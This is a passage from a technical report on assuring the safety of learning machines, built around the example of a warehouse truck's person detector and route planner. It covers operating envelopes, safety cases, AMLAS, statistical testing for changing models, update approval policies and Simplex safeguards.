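Experts can list variables fairly easily, but they struggle to foresee how the variables combine. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore build the envelope from recordings. Every recorded moment becomes a point whose coordinates are the measured variables, which for the truck would be light, speed, load and so on. The method places a smooth bump $\alpha_i$ over each point, with a height of 1 at the point itself and falling towards 0 further away. The bumps are wide where records lie close together and narrow around isolated ones. For any condition $x$, the method combines them into a single score:

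$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition belongs to the envelope if its score reaches a threshold. The engineers hold back some records to set this threshold, choosing a value that wrongly excludes at most an agreed share of such conditions, for example 10%. If they know certain conditions lie outside the envelope, the method shrinks the bumps that contribute most at those points until the score there falls below a fixed cap.

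Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true envelope they knew. For the part that advises pilots to climb or descend, they used 622,110 recorded states. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were in the true envelope. But it accepted only about 60% of the test conditions in that envelope, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of it.

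They also compared the new method with the convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the points. After they removed one region from the data, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region, while the new method accepted 4%. When they also gave the new method examples of excluded conditions, it accepted about 0.6%.

These results are good for describing the conditions a machine has operated in, but they don't show which of those conditions are safe. According to the paper, unsafe conditions in the recordings stay inside the envelope. If the trucks spent a year passing kneeling pickers at full speed and happened not to hit anyone, the method would count that as normal operation.

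A machine that learns makes this worse. When the planner discovers the unlit loading bay, the truck starts to produce records from there, and a data-derived envelope that the manufacturer refreshes every month would soon include the bay. Christensen and colleagues list the ability to take in new data as an advantage of such envelopes, but here it would in effect make the planner's choice of a route count as approval for that route.

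Comparing the two kinds of envelope is the more promising use, and it fits the paper's view that recordings should support expert work. If the recordings include conditions that are missing from the experts' table, the site is using the truck in ways nobody assessed. If the table permits conditions that are missing from the recordings, the manufacturer is claiming safety without experience of them and should back the claim with tests.

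### An envelope for the learning

The operating envelope limits what the truck does, but not how its models may change. The manufacturer needs a second document, a learning envelope, to limit those changes.

| Question | Route planner, learning in service | Person detector, batch updates |
|---|---|---|
| What may change? | Route preferences and chosen speeds | Any parameter of the model |
| How far? | Only aisles on the approved map, never above the speed limiter's setting | Reliable range never below 4 m in good light or 2.8 m in dim light, for every listed posture and type of clothing |
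| From which data? | The truck's own journey times | Images that the manufacturer has checked and labelled |
| How often? | Once a night, with the old version kept | Up to four times a year |
| What forces a new assessment? | A new area, load or type of vehicle in the aisles | A new camera, a missed limit, or an injury or near miss |

The planner's settings have plain meanings, so the manufacturer can directly cap how far learning changes them. The detector's limits have to apply to its measured behaviour. Capping its parameters would achieve little, because nobody can tell from their values how well it detects a person in a dark coat.

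*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a longer list of changes that should prompt a review, including many that leave the model unchanged, such as recalibrated sensors, different payloads, a rearranged workspace or new users. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while a change to the machine's core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. A better average score does not by itself justify releasing an update. If warning signs accumulate, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends freezing the learning, restoring an earlier version, narrowing the operating envelope or calling in a human reviewer.

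The date of the document also matters, because a manufacturer that writes its learning envelope after training can set the limits to fit whatever the new model does. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) requires the developer to publish a fingerprint of the declared scope before training starts. A truck manufacturer could lodge the same kind of fingerprint with its notified body at almost no cost.

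### Linking limits to evidence

The two envelopes state what the manufacturer claims. A *safety case* is the structured argument that connects those claims to evidence. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, note that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act mentions safety cases, but they argue that a good one would give a notified body what it needs to judge an AI safety component. (Homologation is another word for official approval.)

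A safety case starts with one broad claim and divides it until evidence can support each part directly. For the truck, the broad claim might be that it stops before touching anyone in the aisles. That depends on narrower claims:

- The speed limiter holds the truck to the permitted speed. The evidence is an inspection of the limiter and a test of it.
- The truck stops within 3 metres from full speed. The evidence is a set of braking tests, on the assumption that the floor allows braking at 1 metre per second squared.
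- The detector reports every person at 4 metres or more in good light. The evidence is a set of detection tests, on the assumption that the people and clothing in them resemble those on site.

If the warehouse owner polishes the floor, the braking assumption fails, and so does the claim that the truck stops in 3 metres. The broad claim then has no support at full speed, even though every detection test is still valid. An assessor reading a folder of separate test reports could easily miss that connection.

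Under the safety standard UL 4600, an argument is valid if evidence supports all its claims and that evidence rests on objective data, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). An assessor also has to check whether the narrower claims together establish the broad one. For example, tests done only with people standing up cannot support a claim about everyone in the aisle, however objective the data.

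Locherer and colleagues suggest attaching a *safety performance indicator* to each claim, a measurement that shows when the claim may no longer hold. Their example for a person detector is five missed detections in successive camera images. At ten images per second, five misses take half a second, and in that time the truck travels a metre, which is its entire margin. The indicator is therefore useful for correcting the safety case afterwards but too slow to protect the person in front of the truck. It also needs another source of information, such as a laser scanner, because the detector cannot identify its own misses.

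### AMLAS

The best-known method for building such a case for a learned component is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the original at the University of York, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give a later account. It has six stages, which for the truck's detector would look like this:

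1. **Scoping.** The engineers describe the truck, its surroundings and the detector's role, and decide which of the truck's safety requirements the detector has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They turn "give the brakes enough warning" into something measurable, such as detection at 4 metres for every listed posture.
3. **Data.** They specify the images they need for training and testing, and justify why those images are sufficient.
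4. **Learning.** They train the model and record their choices.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on images it has not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They install it and check that the whole truck still meets its safety requirements.

Each stage comes with a template argument that the engineers fill in, and the completed templates form the safety case for the component. After a failure at any stage, they return to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows that the detector misses people in dim light, they may have to tighten the requirements and collect more images.

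AMLAS suits batch updates because the manufacturer can keep the requirements from stage 2 fixed and repeat the later stages for every new version, so the standard does not drop if the model gets worse. Its main weakness is that it assumes the truck's own safety requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. If the hazard analysis left out kneeling pickers, the engineers can complete all six stages flawlessly and still deliver a detector that misses them.

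AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples away from the machine, so it fits the detector better than the planner. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. A model trained this way generates its own experience, so the engineers cannot simply specify a set of images. In stage 3, the engineers write a training plan, a test plan for the developers, and a verification plan that a separate team keeps hidden from the developers.

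Their example, a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods while avoiding an obstacle, is similar to the truck. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones and collide in no more than 10% of trips.

| Test | Reached goal | Average time in risky zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trips | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
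| Verifiers, 500 random trips | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 trips starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the random trips but failed two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the engineers should go back to stage 3. The developers' own tests had not revealed the problem, which is a good argument for a hidden verification plan.

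The example also has the kind of gap an assessor should look for. The requirement limits the vehicle to 20 steps in a risky zone, but the tests report an average of 15.9. Many individual trips could have lasted far longer than 20 steps, so the evidence does not support the claim as written. The vehicle also stopped learning after simulation, so the example does not show how to argue that a planner is safe if it keeps learning in the warehouse.

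### Reassessing only what changed

The detector gets four new versions a year and the planner changes every night, so nobody will rebuild the safety case from scratch each time. The hope is to redo only the parts that a change affects. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes why this is difficult. One change can require many others, and this "ripple effect" is hard to trace through poorly structured documents.

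If the engineers have recorded which claims depend on which parts of the machine, software can help identify what a change affects. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an earlier method that marks each element of the safety case for reuse, rechecking or revision. After a detector update, the braking tests would be marked for reuse and every detection test for rechecking.

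*Dynamic safety cases* go further by keeping the argument connected to data from the working machine. The idea dates from 2015, when *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* illustrated it with an example from aviation. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) apply it to collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence. They look for indicators that engineers can derive from the safety case and measure on the robot, using features such as its force and speed limits. They report that practical applications are still scarce.

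The most ambitious recent proposal is *delta management*, from Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a paper from the company Wybe Labs. It treats compliance as a distance. If $B$ is the range of states that the certifier approved and $S(t)$ is the machine's state at time $t$, then

$$\Delta(t) = d(S(t), B)$$

is zero while the machine stays within the approved range and grows as it moves away. Eide and Holt track four such distances, for the model, its tested abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings. Small deviations lead to closer monitoring and larger ones to tighter limits, suspension or a full re-evaluation. The machine's permissions can shrink automatically but can grow only after a human review, a sensible rule for anything that learns.

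Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have no empirical validation. Nobody can compute $\Delta(t)$ as a single number, so the operator would have to watch a set of stand-in measurements that do not yet have thresholds. A deeper difficulty is that distance from the approved state does not measure how close the truck is to an accident. The truck can move far from its original routes without endangering anyone, and a very small change in the model can shorten its detection range by a metre.

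Their rule for gradual changes in the surroundings also looks wrong for this truck. They call for recertification or a revised envelope instead of tighter limits on the machine, because they consider the old approval no longer right for the place. When winter coats and dim lights cut the detector's range below the stopping distance, the truck should slow down or stop that day, and recertification can follow. One of the other distances might show the problem, but only if somebody has chosen a measurement that reveals it.

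The evidence for this family of methods is thin. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit and record-keeping for machine learning, and found many prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic use. *Towards Safe World Models* likewise finds little direct evidence for automatic recertification of systems that keep changing.

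### Can a change inside a neural network stay local?

Partial reassessment depends on the engineers knowing what a change affects. In conventional software, they can often trace which functions call the altered code. In a neural network, the same parameters help produce many different outputs, so training the detector on dark coats may also change how it responds to yellow vests.

Usama and Qadir measured this effect in language models. For each update, they declared the subject it was meant to affect, trained the model, and counted how many of its answers changed on other subjects, using a pool of 34,136 questions. A medical update to one model changed 22% of its answers to medical questions and 10% of its other answers. Rerunning the old model under slightly different computing conditions changed 0.7% of its answers. Across the subject and rule updates they made with one common training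 method, about 7–36% of the changed answers fell within the declared scope.

Most of this did not show in average scores. After the medical update, accuracy on the other subjects rose by about one percentage point, while nearly 8% of those answers switched between right and wrong. Another update was meant to teach the models to file science and technology news under business. Business was always option C in the training questions, and the models partly learned to choose C. More than 80% of the changed answers outside the news task changed to C.

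The developers also could not have predicted the effects from a description of the update, because such descriptions identified which answers outside the declared scope would change about as well as a coin toss. A short trial run of the training predicted these changes much better, but to hold the unintended changes to 5%, the developers would have had to declare 19–40% of all questions within scope.

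The remedy that worked for Usama and Qadir was to penalise the new model during training for departing from the old model's decisions on ordinary questions. They could then show, with a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled samples, that an update changed no more than 5% of decisions outside its scope. On one of two models, the penalty also removed part of a small improvement in medical accuracy.

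A person detector is a different kind of model and may behave better or worse, but it also shares its parameters between tasks, so an assessor has good reason to expect side effects until the manufacturer has measured them. A 5% limit on changed decisions would be an average, so all the changes could still concern kneeling people. Requiring a new detector to match the old one's decisions would also preserve the old one's mistakes. Because the limit applies to each update separately, twenty updates could in the worst case change every decision outside their scope, unless the manufacturer also compares each version with the reference version.

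For now, the sound place to divide the work is the edge of the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a written contract for each learned part, stating what the part assumes about its surroundings and what its output must satisfy. If a new detector still reports people at 4 metres with the same delay, the evidence for the brakes and the speed limiter remains valid, but the manufacturer has to repeat all the detector's own tests, including those for abilities the update was not meant to change.

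The planner can also break the contract, for example by choosing a route through the unlit loading bay when the detector assumes lighting. When the planner's routes change, the detector's part of the safety case therefore has to be reviewed again too. Zheng and colleagues list certification over a system's lifetime as an open research problem.

### Conditions missing from the documents

Suppose that on November mornings the low sun shines through the open dock door straight into the truck's cameras, and the detector detects almost nothing. The truck is still within its operating envelope, because the envelope specifies the amount of light but not its direction. The light sensor reads 400 lux, well inside the permitted range, and the floor, load and speed are also within their limits.

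An envelope in restrictive mode excludes any condition its table does not list, so this one excludes glare. That may help the manufacturer in a dispute, particularly because the mode comes from a road-vehicle standard that makes the operator responsible for staying within the envelope. It does not protect a picker in the aisle, because the truck has no measurement that would trigger a stop in glare.

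More precision would not have helped, nor would using data instead of experts. Christensen and colleagues' method can discover combinations that no expert thought of, but only among variables that someone chose to record. Checking the envelope against scenarios, as Felske and colleagues do, finds only the gaps that the scenario writers can imagine. An assessor who reads only the documents is limited to the same variables, so visiting the warehouse at eight on a winter morning may reveal more than rereading the table.

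## How much testing a changing system needs

Statistical testing can find hazards that nobody thought to write down. Suppose low sun affects one in a thousand encounters between the truck and a person, and the detector always misses the person in those encounters. A tester who samples the truck's ordinary work all year will meet the problem about as often as the warehouse staff do, even though the operating envelope has no row for glare. But this takes a great many trials, and a change to the model may mean starting the count again.

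### Trials without a failure

Let $p$ be the probability that the detector misses the person in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ in a row without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The tester wants a run so long that a detector with an unacceptable $p$ would probably not get through it. For a confidence level $C$, its chance of getting through should be at most $1-C$, which gives

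$$(1-p)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 encounters without a miss. For any small limit $p$ on the miss rate, the number of encounters needed is close to $3/p$.

The 95% is the chance that the test fails a detector that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000, not the chance that a passing detector meets the limit. A detector that misses only 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still fails about a quarter of the time. A tester who plans from the start to tolerate one miss needs about 4,740 encounters. If the tester switches to that longer plan only after seeing a miss, the chance that a detector exactly at the limit passes rises from 5% to 7.6%, so the tester has to write down the plan before the first trial.

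The encounters must also be independent. At ten images per second, 2,995 images are about five minutes of video, perhaps of one picker in one aisle, so they count as closer to one trial than to 2,995. The scenario tests must also be designed so that the mix of people, places and light matches the warehouse.

Even a clean result at this level is only modest evidence of safety. If the truck meets 20 people an hour and works 5,000 hours a year, it has 100,000 encounters a year, and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 misses.

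### From trials to years

For a machine in continuous use, counting hours makes more sense. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$ requires $T \approx 3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the trucks have to run for about 3 million hours without one. Ten trucks working 5,000 hours a year each would need 60 years. A manufacturer with 600 trucks in use could do it in one year if they all ran the same model and somebody could tell when it failed.

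If every new version starts from zero, the result depends mainly on how long each version stays in use.

| Version in use for | Hours without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One year, on ten trucks | 50,000 | One in 16,700 hours |
| One quarter, on ten trucks | 12,500 | One in 4,200 hours |
| One week, on ten trucks | 960 | One in 320 hours, or roughly 3 per 1,000 hours |
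| One day, on one truck that learns by itself | 14 | One in 4.6 hours |

The bottom row is almost useless as safety evidence. It would describe a detector that retrained itself every night, separately on each truck, so hours from different trucks could not be added together.

Adding a second sensor could greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if the two sensors fail independently. If the camera detector and a laser scanner each miss 1 person in 1,000, and they fail independently, both miss the same person only once in a million encounters. The manufacturer could then test each sensor separately, with about 3,000 trials each, instead of running 3 million trials on the pair. But suppose that 1% of encounters involve dark coats, that each sensor misses a tenth of those people, and that neither misses anyone else. Each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, yet both miss the same person at least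 once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times more often than if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, doubted that separately written programs fail independently, because an input that makes one fail is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

### Two classic results on the limits of testing

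The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. They took a requirement of the sort that applies to aircraft, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing a single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

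They also tested a popular way around the problem, which is to measure how fast a program improves as programmers remove its bugs and then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

A truck with a target of one failure per million hours is in a much better position. Butler and Finelli classed such rates as moderate, and their argument does not show that testing for them is hopeless. It does rule out the claim, which manufacturers of learning machines will want to make, that the failure rate has fallen with every update and must be tiny by now. Butler and Finelli also assume a constant failure probability in their formulas, and they point out that a changing one would make the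 task even harder.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record says about the future. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failure should put the chance of another $t$ clean hours at

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After $t_0$ clean hours, the chance of another $t_0$ clean hours is only 50%. Ten trucks that complete a clean week on a new version have run 960 hours in total, but the observer can be 95% confident of only another 50 clean hours, which is less than half a day of the fleet's work.

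Littlewood and Strigini likewise find that a manufacturer's good reputation gives little assurance. If a development process has succeeded all $n$ times it has been used, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 good detector updates in a row, the chance that the next one is bad is still about 4.5%. They also warn that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit.

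### When the old version's record can count

Under IEC 61508, the general standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, a record of past use counts only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record still has some relevance to the new version, though it is hard to decide how much.

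One answer builds on Bayesian inference, in which an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete set of starting probabilities, which nobody can justify in detail. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, then finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any set of starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs would give.

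For a single version of the truck's detector, suppose that the assessor is 90% confident before testing that it misses at most 1 person in 100,000, and has no further opinion. The requirement is 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic assumption puts the remaining 10% just beyond 1 in 1,000, where the detector is unacceptable but hardest to catch in a test. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the confidence that it meets the requirement is at least

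$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-3})^n}$$

This reaches 95% confidence after 755 encounters instead of 2,995. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports a similar reduction for self-driving cars, from 275 million miles without a fatality to 69 million.

The saving comes entirely from the 90%, so an assessor should ask for the evidence behind it. By the $(n+1)/(n+2)$ formula, a manufacturer could justify 90% with eight earlier detectors that each miss at most 1 in 100,000. But showing that for one detector takes about 300,000 clean encounters. Few manufacturers will have such a history, and those that do may have built it with a different kind of model.

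Guessing at pessimistic starting probabilities cannot replace calculating the worst case for each safety question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that starting probabilities that are the worst case for one question can give an optimistic answer to another.

To use evidence from the old version, the assessor adds a belief about how the two versions compare, for example 95% confidence that the new one is no worse. Salako and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the lowest confidence in the new version consistent with all the stated beliefs and with clean records for both versions.

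When an assessor has 95% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, confidence in the new version rises as the old version's clean record grows, but then peaks and falls. In one case, with a target of one failure in 100 million trials, the peak comes at about 460 million clean trials of the old version. Confidence falls because the other 5% could consist entirely of cases in which the old version is extremely reliable and the new one is bad. An extremely long clean record makes it more likely that the old version is extremely reliable, so it also makes those cases more likely.

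Hardly any assessor believes that, which suggests the stated belief was too weak. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, therefore use a stronger one, called *unconditional improvement*. Under this belief, however safe the old version is, the new one has probability $\phi$ of being at least as safe. More evidence from the old version then always helps, but only up to a limit. If the old version has an unlimited clean record and the new one has had no trials, confidence in the new one is exactly $\phi$.

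The truck example shows how little testing the old version's record can save. Suppose $\phi$ is 95%, the other figures are as before, and the assessor wants 99% confidence in the new detector. The new version needs 2,421 clean encounters without any old evidence, and 1,667 if the old version has an infinite clean record. Even a record that long saves only about 750 trials, which ten trucks would get through in a few hours.

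Whether a manufacturer may claim unconditional improvement depends on the kind of update. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues have in mind changes like adding an independent monitor that can also trigger the brakes. Barring design errors, the new truck can then fail only where the old one would have failed. Retraining the detector gives no such assurance, because it may cause side effects like those Usama and Qadir found in language models. An assessor should therefore refuse the claim for a retrained network until somebody has tested it for such side effects.

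A change of surroundings can be easier to handle than a change of model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter conditions, where 14% of situations are difficult, to summer conditions, where 9% are. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. The argument doesn't work in reverse, so summer tests can't replace winter ones in this way. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

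Old records are also less useful if they lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that count errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the truck, such a log would count a needless stop and an undetected picker as one error each.

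### Starting with a few trucks

A manufacturer cannot wait 60 years to deploy the trucks, so it may prefer to start with a small fleet and expand while nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much future operation a record without mishaps can support. The assessor supplies the probability that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. If that probability is 92%, then at any point in a mishap-free record the assessor can be 95% confident of no mishap for five times as much operation as the fleet has already completed. After ten trucks had run for a year without a mishap, the assessor could be 95% confident that they would run for another five years without one.

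The period that a clean year covers shrinks if the fleet grows, because more trucks use it up faster. With a steady flow of new trucks, it is about a year and a half. In the paper's example of vehicles on a restricted site, five pilot vehicles run for two years, then ten more arrive each month, which cuts the period to 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

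This is a sensible way to plan the launch of a fixed design, but it fits a learned detector poorly. It is hard to see how anyone could be 92% sure that a camera system will never miss a person. Bishop and colleagues do not expect such confidence for self-driving cars on public roads either, and they describe an extension for systems with a small but non-zero failure rate. The method also assumes that the system stays the same. A new version has no past operation when it starts work, so the people in the aisles depend entirely on the assessor's prior belief. If the 95% applies to each version separately, a fleet that changes its model weekly has a 95% chance of getting through each week safely but only a 7% chance of getting through the year.

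### Small losses that add up

The alternative is to compare versions directly, which needs fewer trials because it avoids estimating a tiny failure rate. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that a new detector's detection rate is at most 0.5 percentage points lower than the old one's. If the two detectors are equally good and disagree on 1% of encounters, running both on the same 2,500 or so encounters gives an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence. If they disagree on 4%, the same test needs about 10,000 encounters.

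Using that allowance repeatedly lets small losses add up, as with the updates that each shortened the detector's range by 10 centimetres. If a detector starts by finding 99% of people and loses 0.5 percentage points in each of ten updates, it ends up finding 94%, so it misses six people in a hundred instead of one. Comparing all ten versions with the reference version would limit the total permitted loss to 0.5 points.

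Medical statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It first worried them in drug trials, where each new drug only had to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that sorts patients into two groups, with an allowance of 5 points. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on another, alternating between the two measures. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then swung between worse and better. These are the final detection rates:

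| Approval policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then swings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, under an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version caused the decline in the left-hand column. Comparing only with a fixed reference version also has a weakness, as the right-hand column shows. Once the model had improved well beyond the original, this policy allowed later versions to lose much of that improvement.

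Letting the truck's detector get worse after it has improved would be hard to reconcile with the duty to minimise risk, so the sensible rule is to compare each new detector with both the reference version and the best version approved so far.

Feng and colleagues assumed for most of this work that the patient population stays the same. When they let the ranking of the models change over time, their error-controlled policy ended with a detection rate of 63%, while the original model would have reached 77%. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only while the data keep the same distribution, and looks for policies that still work when the distribution changes. Conditions in a warehouse change every winter, so a detector that beats the old one on July recordings may be worse in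 December. The comparison should therefore include recordings from both seasons.

### Twenty chances to be lucky

Repeated testing also produces false approvals by chance. Suppose a manufacturer proposes 20 updates, none with any real benefit, and releases an update if a test shows an improvement at the 5% level. Each useless update has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

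$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

At four updates a year, the manufacturer would reach that 64% in five years without doing anything dishonest. A manufacturer that trains 20 candidates for every release and submits the best one would reach it in one quarter.

The standard remedy is an *error budget*. The manufacturer fixes the total chance of a false approval, such as 5%, and divides it among all the tests. With 20 tests, each gets 0.25%. This doubles the number of clean encounters the zero-failure test requires, from 2,995 to 5,989, which is a reasonable increase for covering five years of updates.

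More testing is needed if nobody knows how many updates there will be. The manufacturer could assign half of the budget to the first update, a quarter to the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But each halving adds about 690 encounters to the test, and the twentieth update would need nearly 17,000. Feng and colleagues reduce this burden by letting the budget refill as old tests drop out of a moving window, but the guarantee then covers only the window. They acknowledge that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest that a fully automatic policy may not be the answer for anyone who wants both, and that experts could, for example, carry out a full review every couple of years.

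### Wearing out a test set

All these calculations assume that the developers did not adapt the model to the test. That assumption becomes less plausible each time they test on the same recordings. Suppose a new detector fails, and the developers learn that it missed three people beside the blue racking. They add images of blue racking to the training data, and the next version passes. It may have improved in general or only learned those scenes. Even a "pass" or "fail" alone gives the developers a little information about the test set, and after dozens of attempts they can end up selecting versions that suit its peculiarities.

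*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) found in simulations that developers who tried 100 candidate updates on one test set without any correction released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%.

The same work separates two rules that are easy to confuse in a test report. The first releases an update unless a test detects harm, and the second releases it only if the tests show that any loss is within the limit. In a simulation with 32 subgroups and 512 test cases in each, one subgroup lost 2.2 points when the limit was 2, while all the others improved. The first rule released this update in 99.7% of trials, and the second in 2.6%. The breach was tiny, so tests for harm would be expected to miss it. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the update, because under the first rule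 a manufacturer can pass by testing too little to notice anything. The drawback of the second rule is that the more subgroups there are, the more often a perfectly good update fails in one of them.

Fresh data are the cleanest remedy, and trucks can collect them quickly. Ten trucks with 20 encounters an hour each gather 3,000 in 15 hours of work. The new detector can process the same camera images while the old one still controls the brakes, so the test need not endanger anyone. The main expense is establishing whether a person was really there, which takes another sensor or someone to watch the recordings.

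When fresh data are scarce, developers can use a *reusable holdout*, a test set that returns only coarse or slightly randomised results, so that each attempt reveals very little about the data. Feng and colleagues point out that such methods cannot evaluate an update that relies on measurements missing from the old data. If the new detector uses an additional infrared camera, the manufacturer still has to collect new recordings.

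*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) combines limited feedback with an error budget in a method called REUSE. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and counts only those where one succeeds and the other fails. For example, a new detector might find nine people the old one missed, and miss one the old one found. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 1.1% of the time. That result would pass a single test at the 5% level, but not if the 5% were divided equally among 20 tests, leaving 0.25% for each. REUSE spreads one error budget over every comparison that could arise, whatever the earlier decisions were, and developers learn only whether each version was promoted.

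*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) goes further and proves a limit for any number of updates, whoever or whatever proposes them. Its subject is AI systems that analyse experiments, for example to decide whether two medicines are equivalent. The user sets a maximum error rate $\alpha'$ for each version and a lifetime risk $\delta$ of ever deploying a version that exceeds it. The chance of a false positive in any later decision is then at most

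$$\alpha = \alpha' + \delta(1-\alpha')$$

With an $\alpha'$ of 4% and a $\delta$ of 1%, that comes to just under 5%. A machine with nightly updates would need this kind of guarantee. Updates with low enough error rates still have a high probability of approval.

The proof covers error rates only under simulated conditions. That suits the analysis of experiments, where statisticians can often specify the relevant conditions in advance, but a warehouse is much harder to simulate completely. If the simulation omits low sun through the dock door, a detector that fails in glare can still pass every nightly test.

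## Proofs and fixed safeguards that bound learning

A planner that changes every night never stays the same long enough to build a useful test record. A fixed safeguard avoids this problem. If an engineer proves that the truck's speed limiter works, the proof holds for every planner the truck could learn. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III calls for this kind of evidence.

But a fixed limit slows the truck in empty aisles as much as in crowded ones. Engineers have therefore developed safeguards that intervene only when the learned part is about to cause a hazard.

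### A trusted backup controller

The *Simplex architecture* combines a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two controls the system (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). Engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them while the systems ran.

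The proof concerns *recoverable* states, from which the safe backup controller could still avoid the hazard if it took over immediately. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the action would take the machine out of these states and, if so, hands control to the backup. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, however bad the learned controller is.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues added learning to this design. Their simulated rover drove among obstacles at up to 0.8 metres per second, and its backup braked to a stop and turned to a clear heading. While the backup was in control, the software retrained the learned controller and penalised it for each proposal that would have led to an unrecoverable state. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 small updates. The researchers then ran the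 learned controller without the backup from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of those runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached its target more often.

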